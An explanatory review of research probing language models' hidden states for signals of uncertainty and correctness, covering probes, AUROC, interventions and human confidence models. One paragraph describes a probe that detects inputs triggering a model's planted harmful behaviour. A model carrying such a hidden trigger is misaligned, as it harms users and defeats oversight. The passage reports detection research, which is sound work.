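# Internal representations of uncertainty and correctness inside language models

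## The question and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing, and it answers questions the same way, one small piece at a time. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the intermediate results of the long calculation that produces an answer. Researchers can often use these results to predict whether the answer will be right and how much answers would vary over many attempts. They have also found individual units that widen or narrow the model's spread of probabilities. People still disagree about what these signals represent.

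*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models on trivia and other factual questions. When asked for the birth year of the American wrestler Yokozuna, Mistral 7B Instruct, a fairly small model, answered 1972 instead of 1966. The researchers computed a score from the numbers inside the model just after it processed the question, before it began to answer. The score was very low for this question, so an observer could have predicted the error.

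They chose this case as an example because it was extreme. On the same list, the model gave 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, with one of the highest scores of any wrong answer. Across all the birth-year questions, the score is a useful but imperfect guide. A randomly chosen question that the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it got wrong about 76% of the time.

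A score like this might reflect something like the model's estimate of its own chances of being right, or it might reflect an ordinary fact about the question, such as how famous the person is. Famous people's birth years appear more often in the training text, so fame and accuracy would go together even if nothing in the model represented its own performance. The right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which fits both explanations equally well. Which explanation is correct matters for whether a model's confidence is first-order (just the strength of the case for an answer) or second-order (a partly separate evaluation of the answer). It also matters for higher-order theories of consciousness, which require a system to represent its own states.

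### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, one of the Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B). The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and in the models discussed here it usually has a few thousand entries.

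Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the state at one token take in information from the states at earlier tokens, and never from later ones. That is how the state at the end of a question about Yokozuna can come to depend on his name. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each state on its own, and researchers often trace the recall of stored facts to these parts. Neither part overwrites the state. Each adds its output to what was there before:

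new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the state at any layer equals the token's starting list plus everything that the layers so far have added. So it makes sense to think of a piece of information as a direction in the space of hidden states. A layer can add this direction, and an experimenter can look for it, add it or remove it.

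After the last layer the model rescales the final state and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the first pair to 4 and 0 keeps the tokens in the same order but concentrates the probabilities, to about 0.98 and 0.02.

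The output distribution is the set of probabilities over possible next tokens, or over possible answers. The program picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the calculation again. At temperature zero, the setting that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, it always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and more likely tokens come up more often. The log-probability of a token the model produced is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

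Attention runs only backwards, so a hidden state can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. At the last token of the prompt, the state can draw on the whole question but none of the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reads states there for this reason, and also because a single matrix multiplication turns the final state at that position into the logits of the answer's first token. Signals found there are prospective, while signals found at the post-answer token, the first token after the answer, are retrospective because the model's input then includes its own answer.

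### Linear probes and what they show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a hidden state as a weighted sum of the state's numbers. To build theirs, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put trivia questions to a model, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answers right or wrong. They averaged the states that came before right answers and, separately, the states that came before wrong ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w. To score a new state h, they subtracted the midpoint μ of the two averages and measured how far the remainder extends along w:

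score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

If hidden states had only two numbers, the average might be (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages. Many other studies find the weights by logistic regression, in which an algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on labelled examples.

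The researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions to find the layer where the probe worked best, which for Mistral 7B was halfway through the model's layers. The Yokozuna question came from a different collection, which they had not used to train this probe. Testing on new questions is a minimum requirement, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples.

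The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that its score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, three right answers might score 2, 1 and −1, and two wrong answers 0 and −2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The 76 in 100 for the birth-year questions is an AUROC of 0.76.

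AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a cut-off chosen on one set of questions will work on another. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the Mistral 7B probe into a yes-or-no predictor, with a cut-off chosen on the trivia questions, its predictions on the birth-year questions were correct only 52% of the time, even though the order of the scores carried over. AUROC measures sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely confidence agrees with the actual rate of success. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), draws this distinction between sensitivity and calibration.

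The right baseline for a probe's AUROC is sometimes higher than 0.5. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that uses the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests. Its AUROC is 0.881 over 444 tasks. But prompt length alone reaches 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder, so a probe could achieve part of its score by detecting length. Another check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

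Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which a probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. It may pick up a feature that merely accompanies the target, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. It may find information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A complicated probe may compute the property itself from other information in the state, which is why researchers tend to prefer linear probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review, notes the common view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, but that assumption needs its own evidence. A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that the property is absent, since the state may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

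A probe can score highly even when it is unclear what its direction represents, as a result described by Barez and colleagues shows. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no when a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous. They then applied it to a model with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour, which appeared nowhere in the probe's training examples. The probe identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers attributed this to the two groups of hidden states lying so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. The probe is therefore good enough for a safety alarm, but its high score is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

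### Changing a state to see what happens

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. This is called a causal intervention, and there are four common kinds.

Steering changes the hidden state h to h + αv while the model runs, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe.

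Patching copies a hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying a state from the first run into the second changes the second answer to Paris, that state carried the information that determines the city.

Ablation removes part of a model's activations, either by replacing a component's output with zero or an average value, or by subtracting the hidden state's projection onto a probe's direction.

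Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on the state at another, which shows whether information has to travel by that route.

A successful patch shows that a state is sufficient to produce the effect in that setting, and a damaging ablation shows that the model needed what the experimenter removed. Null results are weaker evidence. Models often carry the same information along several pathways, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the model wasn't using the information. Steering along one direction can disturb several features at once, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the direction's label. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

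### Difficulty, spread, truth and correctness

We can't say what a probe has found without knowing what its labels measured. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of "metacognition" in the research on language models, and some of the disagreement probably comes from studies using one word for different quantities. Four of these quantities are easy to confuse, and each has a value for the Yokozuna question.

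A probe could predict fairly well whether a model will answer correctly by detecting only the question's difficulty. Yokozuna's birth year, for example, is harder than Einstein's for almost any person or model. One way to control for difficulty is to compare two answers that the same model gave to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that some signal of correctness remains.

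The spread of the model's answers depends on both the model and the question. If Mistral 7B answered 1972 in all twenty random draws, the spread would be zero, and if it gave nine different years, the spread would be wide. With free-form answers, researchers often group those with the same meaning before measuring the spread, and they call the result semantic entropy. Neither measurement requires knowing the right answer.

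Truth is a property of a statement, so "Yokozuna was born in 1966" is true no matter who writes it or what a given model would have answered. *LUMOS* (2026) trains probes to detect truth in this sense. It gives each question one correct and one incorrect answer and trains the probe to tell the two texts apart. The model need not have written either text. A successful probe shows that the model's hidden states separate correct answers from incorrect ones when both are supplied, which can be true even for questions the model would get wrong on its own.

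Correctness is whether the answer this model gives is right. The answer 1972 is wrong, but another model might get the same question right, and so might the same model on another random draw.

Spread and correctness are the pair that most often misleads, because in a competent model they usually agree: a model that does well on a subject does so by settling on the right answer again and again. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, give each a number for multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is the probability that the model puts on the right option. Output consistency is

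1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log M, when all the options are equally likely. Consistency therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and one of the three unlikely options is correct. Accuracy is then 0.01. In natural logarithms, the likely option contributes about 0.030 to the entropy H and each of the others about 0.046, so H is about 0.168. Log 4 is about 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. If the likely option had been correct, accuracy would have been 0.97, but consistency would still have been 0.88 because the formula doesn't depend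 on which option is correct. A model that spread its probability evenly would have a consistency of zero but a higher accuracy, 0.25.

Yax and colleagues found many such cases in a set of medical exam questions, where one of their models reliably gave the same wrong answer each time it was asked a given question. They argue that this should be expected because training text contains falsehoods, and a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact, with the same internal signal for both.

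## When a signal is about the model itself

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a medical question every time, and a probe on its hidden state gives a high score. The score is accurate if it stands for how settled the model's answer is, but mistaken if it stands for the answer being right. AUROC doesn't determine which reading is correct, because that depends on what the hidden state represents, and most philosophers hold that representing something requires more than correlating with it.

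### What it takes to represent something

Accounts of representation usually start from information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, draws on a tradition associated with Fred Dretske, in which a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. Probes matter on this view because they show what information a model's activations carry. But carrying information is not enough for representation. The length of a programming prompt carries information about whether a model will solve the task, yet nobody thinks the prompt represents the model's chances. Dretske's notion of information is also too strict to fully explain representation, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, whereas representations can be false.

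Harding (2023) also requires that the system use the information to perform its task and that the state could, at least in principle, be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the second requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails.

Asking when a state would be mistaken helps to find out what it represents. Mistral 7B had a high score just before it gave the wrong birth year for A. A. Milne. The state was wrong if it represents that the model will answer correctly, but right if it represents that the person in the question is famous. To choose between these interpretations, an experimenter has to find out which one the rest of the model relies on.

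"Milne is famous" and "Yokozuna was born in 1966" are first-order contents because they are about the question or the world. A metarepresentation is about another representation, for example that the state at the end of the question favours 1972. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains the difference with an analogy from programming. Every program uses the values it holds in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model always uses its hidden states, but it is an open question whether any part of the model also describes them.

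A self-directed representation is about the model's own states or performance. Some metarepresentations are not self-directed, such as a teacher's thought that a pupil believes Yokozuna was born in 1972. A state meaning "this system gets most wrestlers' birth years wrong" would be self-directed but not a metarepresentation, because it would be about the model's performance rather than any of its representations.

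### Fleming and Daw's models of confidence

Research on human decisions has a more exact vocabulary for confidence and uses the word "order" differently. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how a person becomes confident in a choice. In each model, something moves left (d = −1) or right (d = 1), and the person chooses a direction a. The person's confidence z is the probability that a = d, given their internal states.

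The first-order model has one noisy internal variable, which drives both the choice and the confidence:

X_act ~ N(d, σ²)

This means that X_act comes from a normal distribution centred on the true direction, with variance σ². The person chooses right if X_act is above zero and left otherwise. If the two directions are equally likely beforehand and σ is 1, Bayes' rule gives

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act|))

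When X_act is 0.3, the person chooses the right-hand option with a confidence of about 0.65. When X_act is 0, confidence is 0.5. Confidence never falls below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the left-hand option would have made the person choose it instead. The person can therefore be unsure but can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

People notice their own slips within moments, even in simple laboratory tasks. Brain damage can make people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. Fleming and Daw cite patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who showed this pattern on a visual task.

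Their second-order model therefore gives confidence its own variable, X_conf. Both variables are noisy samples of the same stimulus, and a correlation ρ describes how far their noise is shared. The process that computes confidence has no direct access to X_act. It has X_conf and the choice, and it combines them:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what X_conf alone suggests about the direction. The second is how likely the person was to make the choice they made if d was the true direction. Confidence is the result for the direction the person chose.

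Suppose both variables have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 0.6, the person chose right, and X_conf is −1. From X_conf alone, the probability of rightward motion is 0.12. Given this X_conf, X_act would have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 if the motion was rightward, so the probability of choosing right would be 0.40. If the motion was leftward, the mean would be −1 and the probability 0.106. Multiplying gives 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.048 for rightward motion and 0.88 × 0.106 = 0.093 for leftward motion. Confidence is the first product divided by the sum of both, which is 0.34, so the person thinks the choice was probably a mistake. This is higher than 0.12 because choosing right is itself evidence of rightward motion. If ρ were 1, with equal noise, the two variables would be identical and the model would reduce to the first-order one.

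A postdecisional model falls between these models. Its confidence uses X_act plus a further sample of the stimulus, X_new. If X_act is 0.3 and X_new is −1, the probability that the rightward choice was correct falls to about 0.20. So this model also detects errors, but only by sampling the stimulus for longer. People seem to do something similar. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, a study of electrical activity in the human brain, reports that evidence keeps accumulating after a decision, even without further sensory input, and that delayed judgements of performance draw on it.

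All three models predict that confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus after right choices and falls with it after wrong ones, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them. Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice changes confidence, as in the change from 0.12 to 0.34. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports some support for this from two experiments, in which people's confidence followed their accuracy more closely when information about their own action was available. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a choice, which appeared in only one of the experiments.

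In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean, Daw and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to language models, treating the log-probability of the answer as the first-order signal. They generated every answer at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a low probability alone could flag an unlikely draw.

With four options, the probability of the most likely one can't go below 0.25, so the floor is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict its own accuracy on four-option medical questions, and its predictions on new medical topics never fell below 25%, even for the many questions it reliably got wrong. One would expect this if the model had learned to read a first-order signal.

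### Why a second-order signal need not be about the model

Singh and colleagues use "second-order computation" to mean metarepresentation, whereas Fleming and Daw use their term to describe where the evidence for confidence comes from. A system can be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense without representing any of its own states.

In the numerical example, X_conf is a second sample of the stimulus, and noticing the error requires comparing the choice with this other evidence about the direction of motion. Similarly, a student who rereads the question about Yokozuna, remembers 1966 and sees 1972 on the page can tell that the written answer is wrong. She only needs to think about the wrestler and the writing, not about her own mind. Kumaran and colleagues think an evaluation happens after an answer. They compare it to recognising an answer rather than recalling it, and say that it assesses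 how well the answer fits the question, which also describes a second look at the question.

There is a case for reading more into Fleming and Daw's model, because its second factor involves inferring X_act, the state behind the choice, which they describe as inferring the state of the decider. The model also needs to know how noisy that state usually is. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, a study of how much control people feel over an action, makes the same point about a similar model, in which people must estimate the noise in their own perception.

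But the formula specifies only what the confidence should be, and Fleming and Daw say they are agnostic about the mechanism. As long as the noise stays constant, confidence depends only on X_conf and the choice, so a system could produce the same numbers from two fixed curves, one for each choice, without representing X_act or its noise. Confidence that adjusts correctly when the noise changes would be better evidence that the system represents the noise. The formula also applies whether the choice is one's own or someone else's. Fleming and Daw introduce it with one person rating another person's decision and then apply it within a single individual.

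### Five tests

These distinctions suggest five tests for a signal inside a model.

In the difficulty test, the experimenter holds subject matter and difficulty fixed and checks whether the signal still follows the model's success. Fleming and Daw motivate the test by contrasting second-order inference with "a passive sensitivity to the difficulty of the decision". To control for difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times and counted the right answers. Their signal still improved predictions of whether a second attempt would succeed. A hidden state depends only on the model and the text, so a prospective signal has the same value every time the model reads the same question. The experimenter therefore has to compare different questions of equal difficulty, or different models on one question. After an answer, the experimenter can compare a right and a wrong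 answer to the same question, but a detector of true statements would also pass that version of the test.

A signal passes the disagreement test if it can count against the answer the model chose, as 0.34 did above. The test comes directly from the contrast between Fleming and Daw's models. A purely first-order signal fails it, but a postdecisional system passes.

A signal passes the privileged-information test if it contains information about the model's performance that an observer of the same text lacks. Singh and colleagues treat passing as necessary for introspection but argue that it is not sufficient. They point out that detecting a text's sentiment also involves reading out hidden states, yet nobody takes this to show that a model introspects on its sentiment representations. A model might also predict its own answer to a hypothetical question by simulating the processing that would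 produce it. This could give the model an advantage over an observer even if none of the model's states describe its processing.

The intervention test, which applies Harding's requirement of use, is whether changing the signal changes what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues show why decoding isn't enough. At some token positions after the answer, a probe could predict whether the model would endorse its answer. But when the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the original hidden states at those positions did not repair error detection. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is an attempt to meet the intervention test for decisions to abstain from answering.

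The authorship test checks whether the signal distinguishes the model's own answer from the same answer supplied by someone else. Fleming and Daw's formula shows why authorship should matter. In the example, the person's confidence in the rightward choice was 0.34. If a stranger with equally good but entirely independent perception had made the same choice, ρ would be 0 and the formula would give 0.42, because the stranger's choice doesn't share the person's own noise and so deserves more weight. Kumaran and colleagues come close to this test when they replace "Your answer" in the prompt with "The candidate's answer", but most of the answers they supplied were new wrong ones, so the content changed along with the apparent author.

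The tests a signal must pass depend on the claim being made about it. If the definition of a representation includes use, a signal must pass the intervention test to count as one. A second-order confidence signal must pass the disagreement test, but a self-directed signal need not, since a state that represented "my top option has a probability of 0.9" would be about the model and could never disagree with its choice. Introspection requires privileged information, but a signal can be about the model without it. For example, a model could learn from its training text that systems like it are bad at arithmetic and represent that fact about itself.

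No single test is enough to show that a signal is about the model itself. A signal that fails the difficulty test could still be about the model, as when a student expects to fail an exam because it is known to be hard, but there would be no reason to prefer that reading to the simpler one, that the signal tracks difficulty. The authorship test matters for claims that a signal is about an answer as the model's own.

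### The tests on four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four cases: the probability of the top token, an internal detector of famous names, a car's fuel gauge, and a teacher marking another person's exam paper.

| Case | Difficulty | Disagreement | Privileged information | Intervention | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails |
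| Famous-name detector | fails | partly | mostly fails | may pass | fails |
| Fuel gauge | passes | passes | passes | passes if something acts on it | passes |
| Teacher marking a paper | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |

A signal can be private and causally important without being about the model. The top-token probability is hidden from anyone who sees only the text, and changing it changes the answer. But it can be entirely first-order, measuring only how strongly the model's processing supports, say, 1972 as the next word. The probability of 1972 after the question is also the same whether the model or someone else proposed that answer.

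The famous-name detector might well affect the model's behaviour, for example by making it decline questions about obscure people. Its value can be low when the model gives a firm answer, which is a weak kind of disagreement, but the value is the same whether the answer is 1966 or 1972. An observer who knows who is famous has nearly the same information, except about how often each name appeared in the model's training text.

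The fuel gauge passes all five tests if, say, the car limits its speed when the tank is low. It can read nearly empty just after the driver has decided to skip a petrol station, and it responds only to its own tank. The gauge represents something about the car that contains it, but it isn't a metarepresentation, because fuel doesn't represent anything. A model could contain a similar signal. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. The rule could be reliable, but it would respond to the state's size, not to what the state represents. A signal that passes all five tests may therefore represent something about the model without being a metarepresentation.

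A model processing an answer it has just written is most like the teacher. She can find the mistakes in a paper without access to the student's mind, and she could mark her own old exam the same way without remembering that she wrote it. If she knew it was hers, she should give its agreement with her less weight. With the earlier numbers but an X_conf of +1, so that the second sample supports the choice, the formula gives 0.92 for one's own choice and 0.98 for an independent stranger's. A signal that made this adjustment would be much better evidence of self-directed content than the ability to find mistakes.

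### Whether one state can do both jobs

The disagreement test assumes that confidence about an answer needs its own state. One could object that a single state might have both kinds of content, since on some theories what a state represents depends partly on what later processes use it for. The strength of the evidence for 1972 determines which word comes out, and the same quantity might also determine, in a later layer, whether the model adds "I'm not sure". That second use would make it an estimate of the model's own reliability. Singh and colleagues allow for this possibility by treating a separable second-order mechanism as the sign that experiments can look for, not as part of the definition, because some accounts of introspection don't require one.

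The objection is right that failing the disagreement test doesn't rule out self-directed content. But using a signal for a second purpose doesn't automatically give it a second content. A smoke detector that sounds an alarm and opens a vent still detects only smoke. Similarly, "I'm not sure" is an appropriate thing to say when the evidence about Yokozuna is weak, so the signal's first-order content already explains the hedge.

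The two readings are easier to separate in situations where they lead to different predictions. Singh and colleagues used such situations to test a related claim. In earlier experiments, researchers had steered Claude models by adding a concept to their activations, and found that the models could sometimes tell when this had happened. But the trials with altered activations were also exactly the trials where something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept, without altering its activations. The four openly available models they tested often reported an alteration on these trials too, so their reports seem to have depended on whether something was unusual.

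A similar experiment could test whether confidence serves both as evidence for an answer and as a measure of the model's own reliability. The experimenter would give a model good evidence that its recall of birth years is unreliable, and check that the internal evidence for 1972 stayed as strong as before. The model should then hedge more if it uses that strength to measure its own reliability, and hedge as much as before if its hedging depends only on the strength of the evidence for 1972. More hedging would be inconclusive, because the model could be combining an ordinary fact from the prompt with an ordinary first-order signal about the birth year. But if hedging never changed under such evidence, there would be little reason to think the state also represents the model's reliability.

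## Predicting success from the question alone

People often feel that they know something they can't recall, an experience psychologists call the feeling of knowing. In the 1960s the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, asked whether they would recognise it in a list. On a later test, they picked the right answer more often when they had expected to recognise it.

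Hart thought that memory has a monitor that can check whether an item is stored without retrieving the item. On this direct-access explanation, the feeling of knowing is accurate because it comes from the memory itself. Lynne Reder argued that the feeling comes from how familiar the question's wording is. In her experiment with Frank Ritter, people practised arithmetic problems and then had less than a second to choose between recalling an answer and working it out. When a new problem combined the numbers of a practised one with a different operation, people tended to choose recall, although they had never learned the answer. Asher Koriat proposed that the feeling comes from partial information people recall while trying to remember the answer. His participants memorised short strings of letters, and their feeling of knowing a string rose with the number of letters they could produce, even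 when the letters were wrong.

These explanations predict different mistakes. Someone with direct access shouldn't be misled by familiar wording or incorrect partial information. Someone who relies on familiarity will expect to know an obscure fact about a famous person, and someone who relies on partial information will be overconfident when incorrect information comes to mind easily. A language model's prospective signals can be wrong in the same ways, so one can compare their errors with those each explanation predicts.

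### Models trained to predict their own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two estimates, P(True) and P(IK), using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown an answer it has already proposed and asked whether that answer is true or false. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples made it more useful, and for short answers it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts at the question. The researchers point out that whether an answer is right is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote it.

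P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers a question, of the chance that it will answer correctly. Researchers drew 30 answers from the model to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. They then added an output that produces one number at the end of the question, and trained the whole model to make that number match the success rate. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds. Because the target is the success rate, P(IK) can be high even when success doesn't require knowledge. For example, a model that answered "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" by picking integers at random would be right about three times in four.

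On new trivia questions, P(IK) for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics word problems and 0.606 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training it on all of these tasks except the word problems raised its AUROC on the word problems to 0.752. Its ranking of questions transferred better than the probabilities themselves, which were mostly too low on new kinds of task.

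Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own ability or only how hard a question is for any model. They used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. They trained each model to predict its own success, then compared the predictions on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. On the questions only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the questions only B got right, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each model's estimate did depend on its own record, but the gap between the models was only about six percentage points.

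They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted its own success better (AUROC 0.872) than A did (0.846), but both predicted A's success equally well (0.863).

The experiment with A and B is a version of the difficulty test, and P(IK) passes it narrowly. But P(IK) might still measure only how familiar a question is. One model was trained on four copies of a high-quality collection of text, and the other on one copy mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection from the web. A name could easily be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other, and each model's P(IK) would then follow its own success even if it measured only familiarity.

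### Probes on unmodified models

Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole model while training P(IK), so their results don't show whether the estimate existed before training. Yax and colleagues trained a Qwen model to predict its own accuracy, and their results have the same limitation. Probes avoid this problem because they don't change the model.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of a question to predict whether a model knew the answer. The best probe accuracy was over 85% in most setups. But they judged five sampled answers partly by how well the answers agreed with each other, and they used only questions where all five counted as right or all five as wrong. These choices made the task easier and mean that the probes partly learned to predict consistency, as probes trained on semantic entropy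 do.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included every question and labelled it by whether the model answered correctly. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested the trivia-trained probes on other kinds of question without retraining. They also compared the probes with two alternatives.

One was a text-only classifier. It used a numerical summary of the question's wording from a separate OpenAI model, and learned from each model's record on trivia which questions that model tended to get right. The other was the model's stated confidence, which the researchers asked for as a percentage before the model answered. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

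| Questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

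The probe did better than both alternatives on birth years and cities for all six models. On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six, and a more flexible classifier trained on the same text did better for all six. An observer who had seen a model's record could therefore predict its success on trivia well without looking inside it.

The probe transfers to other kinds of questions better than the text-only classifiers do, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's abilities that the question's text lacks. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the comparison, because they trained the text-only classifiers only on trivia. A classifier trained on questions about cities might be able to predict the model's success from the cities' names.

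The models' stated confidence was usually a poor predictor of whether they would answer correctly. Several models had an AUROC at or very near 0.50, the value a model gets by giving the same percentage for every question. Most did not report what a probe could extract from their hidden states. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, whose stated percentages on arithmetic reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

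The probe worked reasonably well after training on only 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from the full set of about 48,500. The signal was weak in the early layers. It was strongest about halfway through three of the smaller models, but in Llama 3.3 70B the best layer was 76 of 80. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the signal grows stronger with model size, but the evidence is thin. They tested only one large model, and it did worse on birth years than four of the other five models.

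It is less clear that there is one signal. The researchers also trained a separate probe on each kind of question. Most of the resulting directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for cities and birth years were similar. The researchers think some of these probes learned cues specific to one set of questions. Trivia covers many subjects, so a probe can't do well on it by learning one such cue, which probably explains why the trivia direction transferred best.

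#### "I don't know" answers

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pushed them to answer. Mistral 7B did so when asked for the birth year of a German royal named Victoria. The probe consistently scored questions that got this reply lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence, with abstention at its lowest end.

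However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe. Part of the direction may therefore reflect whether the model is about to abstain, which would give these questions the lowest scores simply because of how the training data was labeled. They also made no causal intervention, so the result doesn't show that a low score leads a model to abstain.

#### Mathematics and code

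The trivia probes did well on simple arithmetic but were close to guessing on school math word problems. P(IK) likewise scored 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on word problems. Much of the difficulty of arithmetic is visible in the question, since 531 times 955 looks harder than 5 plus 2, while the difficulty of a word problem depends more on the steps needed to solve it.

The set-up may also have contributed to the failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a bare number and gave example answers without working. The models solved 11% to 44% of the problems. Kadavath and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, and their higher AUROC of 0.752 came from a P(IK) trained on several kinds of task. So the failure may be specific to probes trained on trivia.

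Probes can also predict success on code before the model starts writing. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that solved about 40% of the programming tasks at the first attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. To remove the effect of length, the researcher predicted each number in the hidden state from prompt length with a straight-line fit, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models that used length alone did no better than 0.657, so length can't account for most of the probe's success.

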